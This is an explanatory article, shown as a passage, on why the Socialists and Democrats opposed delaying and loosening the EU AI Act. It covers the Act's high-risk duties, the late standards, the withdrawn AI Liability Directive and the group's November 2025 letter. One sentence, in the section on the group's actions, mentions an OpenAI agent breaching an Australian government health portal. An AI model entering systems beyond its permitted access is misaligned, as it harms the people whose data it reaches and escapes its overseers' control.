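# The Socialists and Democrats' opposition to delaying and simplifying the EU AI Act

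## The group, the AI Act and its original timetable

The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) are the centre-left group in the European Parliament, the directly elected chamber that makes EU law together with the Council of member state governments. One of the group's members helped to lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which came into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of the Act's duties were to start later, in stages running to 2027. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out to postpone and loosen some of the duties that had not yet started. The group said it would firmly oppose any delay, but in June 2026 most of its members voted for a law that delays the Act.

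The group held 136 of the 720 seats when the current Parliament first met in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's official results, and it still held 136 in June 2026. Only the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), with 188 in 2024, was larger. A majority is 361 if every member votes. The group and the parties nearest to it, the Greens (53), the Left (46) and the liberals of Renew Europe (77), had 312 seats together, too few for a majority. The EPP and the three groups to its right (the European Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations) had 375 in 2024, enough for a majority without the Socialists and Democrats. A year later the Jacques Delors Institute (2025) counted one more seat each for the Conservatives and the Patriots.

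The EPP also has a majority towards the centre, holding 401 seats together with S&D and Renew. These three groups are the core of the informal coalition behind Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Table.Media's *Von der Leyen coalition* (2025) describes S&D as the second-largest force in that coalition and says it struggles to turn its numbers into influence. The seat count partly explains this, since a partner that the EPP can replace has less to bargain with. But the alternative majority has only 14 seats to spare, spread over four groups whose members vote as individuals, so the EPP has a reason to keep S&D on board and S&D has some leverage.

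### How a bill moves, and where a group can change it

Only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. Parliament then assigns the bill to one or more committees, where a rapporteur steers it and shadow rapporteurs negotiate for the other political groups. The committee votes on a report containing its amendments, and the full Parliament (the plenary) approves a negotiating mandate. The Council settles its own position separately. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission in talks called a trilogue to agree on a single text, which both institutions put to a final vote.

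The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it took three years to pass. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed the deal on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May.

A political group has the most influence early on, when the rapporteur writes the first draft and the shadow rapporteurs trade amendments for votes in committee. A group that loses in committee can try again with amendments in plenary, before the trilogue begins. After the trilogue, members in practice vote yes or no on the whole text, because any amendment would reopen the deal with the Council.

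The group held one of the two most influential roles on the AI Act because one of its members, Brando Benifei of Italy's Democratic Party, was a rapporteur. The other rapporteur was Dragoș Tudorache of Renew, as two committees shared the bill, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Baccini (2024), in *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 that produced the final text. The two committees backed it the following February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. "Now we must move forward with implementation," Benifei said that day.

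A later proposal to reopen the Act therefore meant reopening a deal that one of the group's own members had negotiated. Niestadt (2026) warns in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations.

### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans the riskiest uses, such as social scoring by governments or emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell and use them only if they meet a list of duties. Chatbots and image generators mostly fall a step lower and carry transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at AI-generated content. The Act leaves the remaining, minimal-risk systems largely alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, including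 the large language models behind chatbots. Parliament and the Council added this chapter, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

Most of the later dispute was about the high-risk tier. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out in full.

Annex III to the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk, including hiring, credit, policing and education. A typical example is a CV-screening tool that compares applications with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classes such a tool as high-risk even where recruiters can overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision and could place candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower.

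A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as booking interview slots. Software that profiles people is never exempt. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but the Act requires it to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of those laws and must be assessed by an outside body before sale. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person inside the robot's work cell. This example fits the Act as it stood in 2024, but the 2026 amendments moved machinery under its own sectoral rules.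 An AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not high-risk under Annex I, because nobody gets hurt when it fails.

The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. Under Articles 9 to 15 it must:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life;
- check its training and test data, including for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
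- give users adequate instructions;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must also have a quality-management system and, before selling the product, complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the AI system meets the requirements. Baccini puts the maximum fine for breaching the law's obligations at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

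Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, have lighter duties, but Article 27 imposes a substantial one on some of them, a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use an Annex III system. The European Commission's *Article 27* text requires them to describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. They must also set out the specific harms those people risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority.

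The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover AI in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private firms may count as providing public services. A city council that screens job applicants with AI would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary retailer using the same software would not.

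None of this was to start at once. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the original dates:

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the bans, and the duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; EU governance bodies; deadline for member states to name their authorities and set penalties |
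| 2 August 2026 | Duties for Annex III systems; transparency rules; enforcement; most of the remaining provisions |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for Annex I systems |

The first two blocks of rules took effect on schedule, although many national authorities were not set up in time. The rules covering AI used to assess job and loan applicants were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

### The missing standards

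The Act sets general requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and a legal text of this kind cannot spell out which tests a provider should run or what records it should keep. Harmonised standards provide this detail by translating legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. Companies don't have to use them, but a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities start by assuming that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers.

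In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and that month Euronews (2025) reported their admission that the work would run into 2026. In June 2025 the Commission nonetheless updated its request with a deadline of August 2025, which they also missed. In slides presented to the Council of the European Union, the standards bodies projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and noted that the high-risk duties would start in August 2026.

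The reasons given in the slides are that the standards were the first of their kind and technically complex, that consensus among many interests takes time, and that many of the experts who joined the work were new to drafting standards. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, still took another year. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), and the rest were still in development that month.

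A maker of CV-screening software therefore had to prepare for August 2026 without the standard that would set out the law's requirements in engineering terms. It could interpret the law itself and perhaps redo the work once the standard appeared, or wait and risk being late. Some providers also needed an outside body to assess their system, and member states were slow to designate those bodies.

Parliament and the Council later gave these delays as their reason for moving the dates. In the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they wrote that keeping to August 2026 risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". That is the winning side's account, but PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute that opposes the change, agrees in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* that the late standards put the high-risk rules in jeopardy.

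The remedy was much less obvious, and postponing the duties was only one option. The duties are in the Act itself and do not legally depend on any standard. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that it might offer companies "temporary alternative solutions to provide guidance". Niestadt reports that when the Commission asked for views that autumn, several business representatives wanted a new timetable, while small and medium-sized firms asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

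### The turn to simplification

Late standards alone might have led to a short technical postponement, but they coincided with a change in what the Commission wanted from regulation generally. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. "Excessive regulatory and administrative burden can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies," he wrote. Draghi argued that rules accumulate, with each new layer adding compliance costs and making it harder for new firms to enter a market. He called for simplifying existing EU law, with special consideration for small and medium-sized companies.

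In February 2025 the Commission published *A simpler and faster Europe*, which set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25 percent for all companies, and by at least 35 percent for small and medium-sized ones, before the Commission's term ends in 2029. In October 2025 the European Council, where national leaders meet, also asked for "further ambitious simplification packages", including for digital rules. Parliament was more guarded. In its resolution of 11 September 2025, it asked for laws that do not burden businesses unnecessarily, but insisted that simplification must not weaken digital rights or consumer protection.

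There was also outside pressure. PISM points to American threats of high tariffs over EU digital rules and to the digital industry's lobbying in Brussels, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put at 151 million euros a year, up by more than a third in two years. The spending figures don't show how much of the Commission's agenda resulted from lobbying, and Draghi's diagnosis had plenty of support among European governments anyway.

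It is hard to say whether the diagnosis fits the AI Act, because in early 2025 the high-risk duties had not begun and nobody could measure their actual cost. The researchers Niestadt cites disagree. Luca Holst and colleagues find that some transparency requirements may affect innovation, and want legal definitions of the terms involved. Karin Väyrynen and colleagues argue that the Act "sets guardrails, not barriers" and that legal clarity could make companies more confident about using AI.

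In its work programme for 2025, also from that February, the Commission promised a series of omnibus bills, each amending several laws at once, with a digital one due in the last quarter of the year. It also said it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case in court.

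## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, February to October 2025

The AI Act sets rules for companies and lets authorities fine those that break them, but the fines do not compensate the people harmed. A person who loses money or a job because of an AI system has to sue, usually under national law, which differs among the 27 member states. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier to win.

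Parliament had asked for a law on AI liability in October 2020, by 626 votes to 25 according to the legislative tracker Parltrack. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP, steered that resolution. It would have made operators of high-risk systems liable even when they were not at fault, which went further than the Commission's later proposal. The Commission's text of 28 September 2022, which the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page summarises, would mostly have changed how a claimant could prove a case, and member states would still have decided who is liable for what.

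### How the directive would have helped claimants

In an ordinary fault-based claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused the claimant damage. With AI, much of the evidence is in the defendant's files or inside a system that outsiders cannot inspect.

Under Article 3 of the proposal, someone who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed them could ask the company for its records. If the company refused, a court could order disclosure, even before a lawsuit began. The claimant first had to show that the claim was plausible, and the court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If a defendant in a lawsuit ignored the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

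Under Article 4, a court would presume that the defendant's fault had influenced the AI system's output if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have to establish the fault, such as a breach of a relevant duty in the AI Act, and show that the output led to the damage. The defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only where the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

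Suppose a CV-screening tool has learned from an employer's past hiring decisions to mark down women, and automatically rejects a qualified woman. Without the directive, she can still sue the employer for discrimination. Under EU equality law, once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But she may have nothing except a rejection email. To sue the software maker, she has to prove under national law that it was careless and that its carelessness lowered her score. She may never see how the score was calculated. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit-scoring company's formula as a trade secret, a case Cristina Frattone cites in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

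With the directive, her claim against the software maker could have gone like this:

1. She gathers enough to make the claim plausible, for instance figures showing that the tool rejects far more women than equally qualified men.
2. The maker refuses to hand over its records, and a court orders it to disclose its bias tests.
3. The records show that it never checked its training data for bias, as the AI Act requires. That is the fault.
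4. The court presumes that this failure caused her low score. The maker can rebut this, perhaps by showing that she lacked a compulsory licence and would have scored low anyway.
5. She proves that the score cost her the job, and national law determines whether she can recover the lost pay.

Many screening tools only rank applicants for a recruiter, however, and Recital 15 of the proposal excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI merely supplied information or a recommendation. Frattone thinks this exclusion significantly weakened the directive, because people often follow such recommendations without much scrutiny. She also thinks courts could have closed the gap by analogy with the EU Court of Justice's ruling in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. A decision that an AI had substantially shaped would then not count as a purely human one.

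It is also unclear how much claimants lose without the directive. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, said that victims of AI discrimination still have recourse under national law and that outcomes usually do not differ massively between countries. That may be true of final judgments, but the directive was meant to help claimants get the evidence they need to bring a case.

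### What the Product Liability Directive leaves out

Opponents of the proposal said that the revised Product Liability Directive already did much of what it proposed. That directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Parliament backed it by 543 votes to 6, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

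The Socialists and Democrats had worked on this law too, with the German member René Repasi as a shadow rapporteur. The S&D Group's *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age* called it "a major win" for consumers. It gave the example of malfunctioning parking software, where the driver would not have to prove exactly what was wrong with the code because a court could presume the defect.

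| | Revised Product Liability Directive | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | A defective product, with or without fault | Fault, under national law |
| Who can claim | Individuals | Individuals, companies and other organisations |
| Harm covered | Injury, damage to privately used property, loss of data | Any harm that national fault-based law covers |

The rejected applicant cannot claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which excludes pure financial loss, such as her lost pay, and infringements of personality rights. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The two laws therefore overlap substantially for AI in cars and machines, but much less for hiring, credit and education, where the usual harm is a lost opportunity.

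### From Voss's timetable to formal withdrawal

Parliament suspended work on the liability proposal until it had finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent a version updated to match the Act, and Voss, the rapporteur in the Legal Affairs committee, resumed work on it. On 21 January 2025 he set out a timetable that would have brought the directive to a plenary vote in February 2026. A six-week consultation opened on 3 February 2025, according to Freeman, a lawyer at the firm Covington.

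It had run for eight days when the Commission announced on 11 February that it planned to withdraw the proposal. The AI Action Summit in Paris ended the same day. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation and, according to GZERO Media, urged Europe to choose rules that do not "strangle" the AI industry. The Commission published its work programme that evening, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*, and gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for the withdrawal.

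The Euronews journalist Kroet (2025) reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said Parliament and the Council could still change the Commission's mind by committing to extensive work on the proposal. They had six months to do so. On 31 July a spokesperson confirmed the withdrawal, and the notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October.

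### American pressure or too little support

The argument that American pressure led to the withdrawal rests mainly on timing. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) describes the withdrawal as a surprise. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reports that the Commission added the directive to its list of proposals to withdraw in the final version of the programme. Tiemo Wölken, a German S&D member, pointed out that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had met Vance at the summit. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that Washington had influenced the decision and said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*.

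A work programme takes weeks to prepare, but someone can add one line to it overnight, so the dates fit either account. The Commission's internal documents might show which is right. Wölken asked for them and said the Commission delayed his requests.

Opposition to the directive predated the summit. The Internal Market committee (IMCO) debated the directive on 28 January, and Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports heavy criticism from several groups. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish Conservative who was drafting the committee's opinion, rejected the text outright. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called it "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic". Even Voss said he would consider dropping it if it could not add value.

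National governments were not keen on the directive either. An EU official told Kroet (2025) that they had asked several times what value it would add (*European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules*). Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, describes diplomats as indifferent from the start, while Freeman mentions strong opposition from a coalition of countries. The one exception was Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025 and had expressed interest in continuing.

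IMCO adopted its opinion on 20 May, by 32 votes to 15 according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs committee to propose rejecting it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*, the committee argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already placed more obligations on AI companies, and that the EU should see how they worked first. It also complained that the Commission's impact assessment relied on hypothetical scenarios, and warned of predatory litigation. The vote cannot have caused the Commission's announcement, which came three months earlier, but Złotowski had made much the same points in a January draft.

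The lack of support is much better documented than the American pressure, and it would have been reason enough to withdraw the directive. It explains less well why the Commission acted that week. The file had stalled partly because Parliament had chosen to wait for the AI Act, and Voss had restarted it only three weeks earlier. When the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement", it was therefore making a prediction, since neither institution had settled its position. Frattone similarly concludes that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects were already poor. Voss blamed industry lobbyists, which is consistent with either explanation.

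Virkkunen gave the Legal Affairs committee other reasons on 9 April. She said that member states would each have implemented a directive in their own way, and that the EU should fully apply the AI Act before proposing new rules. Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, quotes her as favouring regulations, which bind all member states directly. Her objection to a directive has some merit, because terms such as "plausibility" and "excessive difficulty" left national courts wide discretion. But it supports using a regulation instead, as Parliament's research service had recommended in September 2024, and the Commission withdrew the directive without proposing one.

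### What the group and its members did

The best-known critic of the withdrawal was Voss, a member of the EPP rather than the Social Democrats. He called it a "strategic mistake" and warned of a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only Big Tech. His party was divided, and his colleague Andreas Schwab wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and look at liability again in two years.

The Socialists and Democrats had supported the directive in the January debate. On 18 February the Luxembourg member Marc Angel read out a reaction from Brando Benifei, co-rapporteur on the AI Act and the group's shadow rapporteur on the liability file. Benifei called the decision "disappointing" and said that common rules would have given consumers clarity. He added that pressure was coming from "global allies" as well as industry (Kroet, 2025, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability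 rules*). The group coordinators on IMCO voted that day to keep working on liability rules. Their vote kept the file open but did not produce a majority for it in May.

The published tally of the May vote does not show how individual members voted. Sasdelli names the EPP, Renew and the Patriots as the groups that rejected the directive in the committee. Given the earlier debates, the 15 votes against the opinion probably came largely from S&D, the Greens and the Left.

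In April, Benifei and Voss wrote to von der Leyen and two commissioners. They proposed an updated directive as part of the digital simplification package due at the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Choosing that package was shrewd, since replacing a patchwork of national rules with common ones can itself count as simplification. The same week, civil society organisations conceded in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) that the proposal "could be improved" but urged the Commission to start preparing new liability rules.

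On 22 July, Wölken announced that he was suing the Commission for documents about its withdrawal of the liability directive and of a separate proposal on patents (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). This transparency lawsuit could not have revived either proposal. The case listed under his name in Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation* concerns the patents proposal.

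Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal, but on 3 December the Legal Affairs committee decided by a large majority not to. According to *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025), opposition from the centre-right was decisive, but progressive members also let the matter go to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit. In 2025, members of the S&D group spoke up for the directive in committee, and Benifei and Wölken acted in their own names, but the group ran no collective campaign comparable to its later defence of the AI Act.

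The group took a clear collective position a year later, when its vice-president Alex Agius Saliba said during a plenary debate on the global governance of AI that withdrawing the directive "was a mistake" and called on the Commission to bring it back. His statement, published on 22 October 2026 in the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, followed an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal and a cyberattack on French supermarkets. He did not explain how the directive would have helped the victims of such attacks. The Commission's 2025 work programme had left open the possibility of a new proposal, and when the Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July 2025, it promised to draw lessons from the earlier negotiations. Because the old procedure is closed, the Commission would have to propose a new text and persuade the governments that had doubted the need for the first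 one.

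## Calls to stop the clock and the group's letter of November 2025

While the liability directive was being withdrawn, a campaign began for the Commission to "stop the clock" on AI Act duties that were already law but did not yet apply. Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Later that month, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson took the matter to the European Council. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) describes him as the first head of government to call for a pause. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* quotes his complaint that the Act would come into force "without there being common standards".

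In early July, more than 45 business leaders asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop". RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs among the signatories. The pause would have covered the rules for general-purpose AI models, due the following month, and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. The signatories wanted it both to give companies time to prepare and to allow "further simplification of the new rules", but they did not dispute the Act's principles.

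Hugo Weber, a vice-president at Mirakl, a software company that signed the letter, was more specific in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). He said that Mirakl was comfortable with 90 percent of the Act, but that nobody could tell him how much a company has to modify an AI system before it takes on the heavier duties of a provider, and that regulators in 27 countries were interpreting the law differently. A two-year delay would not solve either problem unless somebody used the time to write guidance, which the Commission could do without a delay.

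Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier turned the business leaders down on 4 July, saying there would be "no grace period" and "no pause". Five days later, 52 experts, academics and organisations urged the Commission to keep to that position, according to EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025).

Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report had called for simpler EU law, joined the campaign on 16 September, but he wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He said that the Act's bans had "landed without major complications" and that codes of practice and Commission guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what.

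It is hard to see how a pause would reveal the rules' drawbacks, since nobody can observe them until the rules apply. In the same speech, Draghi cited research that EU data-protection law had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones, but he had no such figure for the AI Act. His request makes more sense alongside his proposal that authorities judge AI models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. The Act makes providers do much of the checking before they sell a high-risk system, so Draghi was questioning its approach as well as its timetable.

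On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told Parliament's Civil Liberties committee that there would be no "overall moratorium", which left room to postpone parts of the Act, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). By 7 November Regnier was saying that "a reflection is still ongoing" about delaying "targeted parts". The Financial Times reported that a draft would give companies already using high-risk systems a one-year grace period, according to Nolan's *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (2025).

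### Benifei's defence of the Act

In March 2025, Brando Benifei and seven others who had negotiated the Act defended it in a letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act's rules on such models. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the draft let them choose whether to consider risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

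The negotiators objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights, and that a code of practice cannot narrow a law that Parliament and the Council have agreed. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models the rules cover, which depends on capabilities or reach, with the list of risks developers must then assess. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that repeated the mistake. The signatories included Axel Voss of the EPP, Svenja Hahn of Renew, two Greens, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council under Spain's presidency.

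In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, written after the Act came into force, Benifei argues that a few very profitable companies make deregulation look attractive, while accidents and rights violations get less attention. His European examples are algorithms that affected people applying for state support and algorithms that misjudged students. These cases show that AI can do harm in areas the Act covers, but not that the Act would have prevented it. He also argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they can trust it, as they trust appliances with a CE mark.

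The article helps explain the group's later stand on the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Benifei says Parliament's side obtained this assessment in the negotiations. He writes that it is meant to make an organisation "pause and reflect" before using the system. He thinks public bodies need this discipline more than companies do, because people cannot switch to another state or police force.

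### The letter of 11 November

The group took a collective position when a draft of the digital omnibus leaked. Agence Europe's *With its 'Digital Omnibus', Commission wants to reopen GDPR* describes a working version from 31 October. On 11 November, eight days before the Commission was due to present the final package, the group made public a letter to Virkkunen, according to Stieffatre, in *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms against European Commission's desire*. Six members signed it:

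- Alex Agius Saliba, the group's vice-president for the digital agenda;
- Birgit Sippel, its coordinator, or lead member, on the Civil Liberties committee;
- Brando Benifei, as rapporteur on the AI Act;
- Laura Ballarín, its coordinator on the Internal Market committee;
- Christel Schaldemose, rapporteur on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms;
- Romana Jerković, rapporteur on eIDAS, the EU's rules on digital identity.

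The table compares the AI Act demands in the S&D Group's *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025) with the leaked draft. It draws on summaries of the draft by Agence Europe, CMS (*EU's 'Digital Omnibus on AI' points to pragmatic fixes*, 2025) and datenrecht.ch (*Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts*).

| The group's demand | Its wording | The leaked draft, according to the summaries |
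|---|---|---|
| No delay | "firmly opposes" | A possible change of deadlines; an extra year for watermarking |
| No removal of Article 27 | "a red line" | No removal mentioned |
| No change to Annex III or the definitions | "we oppose any attempt" | No change to Annex III mentioned |
| Stronger AI literacy | "must be enhanced" | More responsibility for the Commission and member states, less for companies |
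| No cut in registration duties | "extremely worried" | Fewer systems to register |
| No wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | "concerned" | Providers and deployers may use it, with safeguards |

The group called only the removal of Article 27, which requires the impact assessment, a red line. It firmly opposed a delay but did not use that phrase for it, which left more room to bargain over dates than over the assessment. Since none of the summaries mentions removing Article 27, the group was probably responding to lobbying rather than to the draft. Greens/EFA complained the next day, in *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025), that lobbyists wanted changes to the assessment. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) later described pressure to weaken or remove it.

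Reports disagreed on whether the AI Act would be delayed, but the group had good reason to object early. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on 10 November that the draft did not stop the clock on the Act. CMS found a grace period only for generative AI already on the market, whose providers would get an extra year to add machine-readable watermarks. But the summary on datenrecht.ch includes a possible change of deadlines to allow for late standards and late national authorities, and by 18 November Euronews reported a postponement into 2027.

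The registration dispute concerns providers that exempt their own Annex III systems from the high-risk duties. The campaign group Liberties calls the duty to register such systems a bare minimum safeguard, which civil society organisations fought for because they saw the exemption as a loophole. Without registration, the public would have no list of the exempted systems.

The group wanted companies to do more to improve AI literacy, so that people could use AI efficiently and safely. The Commission was instead moving towards doing more of this work itself, together with the member states.

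The group's concern about sensitive data is harder to assess. A developer checking whether a CV-screening tool marks down candidates with disabilities needs to know which candidates have disabilities. The Act already allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose under strict conditions, and the draft would have extended the permission to deployers. This would have helped more organisations find out whether their systems discriminate, but it would also have let more of them hold information about people's health, religion or ethnic origin. The group raised the privacy risk but did not explain how deployers should test for bias without such data.

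The group would consider "streamlining and clarification" that removed unnecessary overlap and unjustified burdens, and it was open to making the EU's data laws more consistent. For the AI Act, it wanted the standards finished quickly. It also wanted the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI, to provide guidance on how the Act fits with other laws. These measures would have helped companies without changing the Act, and the group did not name any article it was willing to amend.

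On data protection, the group opposed a narrower definition of personal data, weaker protection for sensitive facts that companies infer about people, and new limits on people's right to see their data. It also opposed letting companies track people's devices on the basis of "legitimate interest" instead of consent.

### Delay and legal certainty

The group wrote that a delay "would only generate legal uncertainty" but did not explain why. Companies had been planning for August 2026, and the proposal to move the date meant they could not know which deadline would apply until Parliament and the Council had voted. That December, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), by the law firm William Fry, recommended that clients keep working on high-risk compliance because it was unclear whether the omnibus would pass.

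The same law firm explained that a delay was meant to avoid a period in which companies must comply with the law but have no technical standards to follow. The European AI Forum, a business association that had signed the July letter, had already warned that the high-risk standards were unlikely to be fully available in time (EAIF (2025)). France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed the postponement at a summit in Berlin in November and said the Act's uncertainties were slowing innovation.

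Finished standards alone would not have been enough. Hanane Taidi, head of TIC Council, an association of testing and certification companies, pointed out in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Until they did so, they could not designate the outside assessment bodies.

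Opponents of a delay worried that proposing one made it less clear when the duties would start, while supporters worried that keeping the original date would leave companies unsure how to meet them. The doubt about the date would end once a delay became law, but the standards would still have been missing in August 2026. The group wanted them finished quickly, but the standards bodies were already far behind, and neither the group nor the Commission could make them deliver in time. Guidance from the AI Office could have filled part of the gap. On legal certainty alone, though, supporters of a delay had the better argument.

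The group had a stronger argument when it wrote that a delay would expose citizens to the harms the Act addresses. An applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool during the delay keeps her rights under equality and data-protection law, but the tool's provider does not yet have to check its training data for bias, keep logs or design the tool so that a recruiter can oversee it. Nobody had measured either the harm an extra year would cause or the cost of complying.

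The Greens made an argument that the Social Democrats had left out. They wrote that stopping the clock because the standards were late would "reverse any incentives for speedy finalisation" and reward those who had tried to slow the work down. If the high-risk duties wait for the standards, a company that dislikes those duties can gain by dragging out the drafting. But the Greens did not say who had done this, and the standards were late even with the August 2026 deadline in place. Their argument is strongest against a delay with no end date, because a new fixed date would restore some of the pressure. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, took a middle position at an IAPP event in 2025, calling a delay "acceptable" but worrying that a long one would make the Act lose momentum.

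### The Commission's evidence

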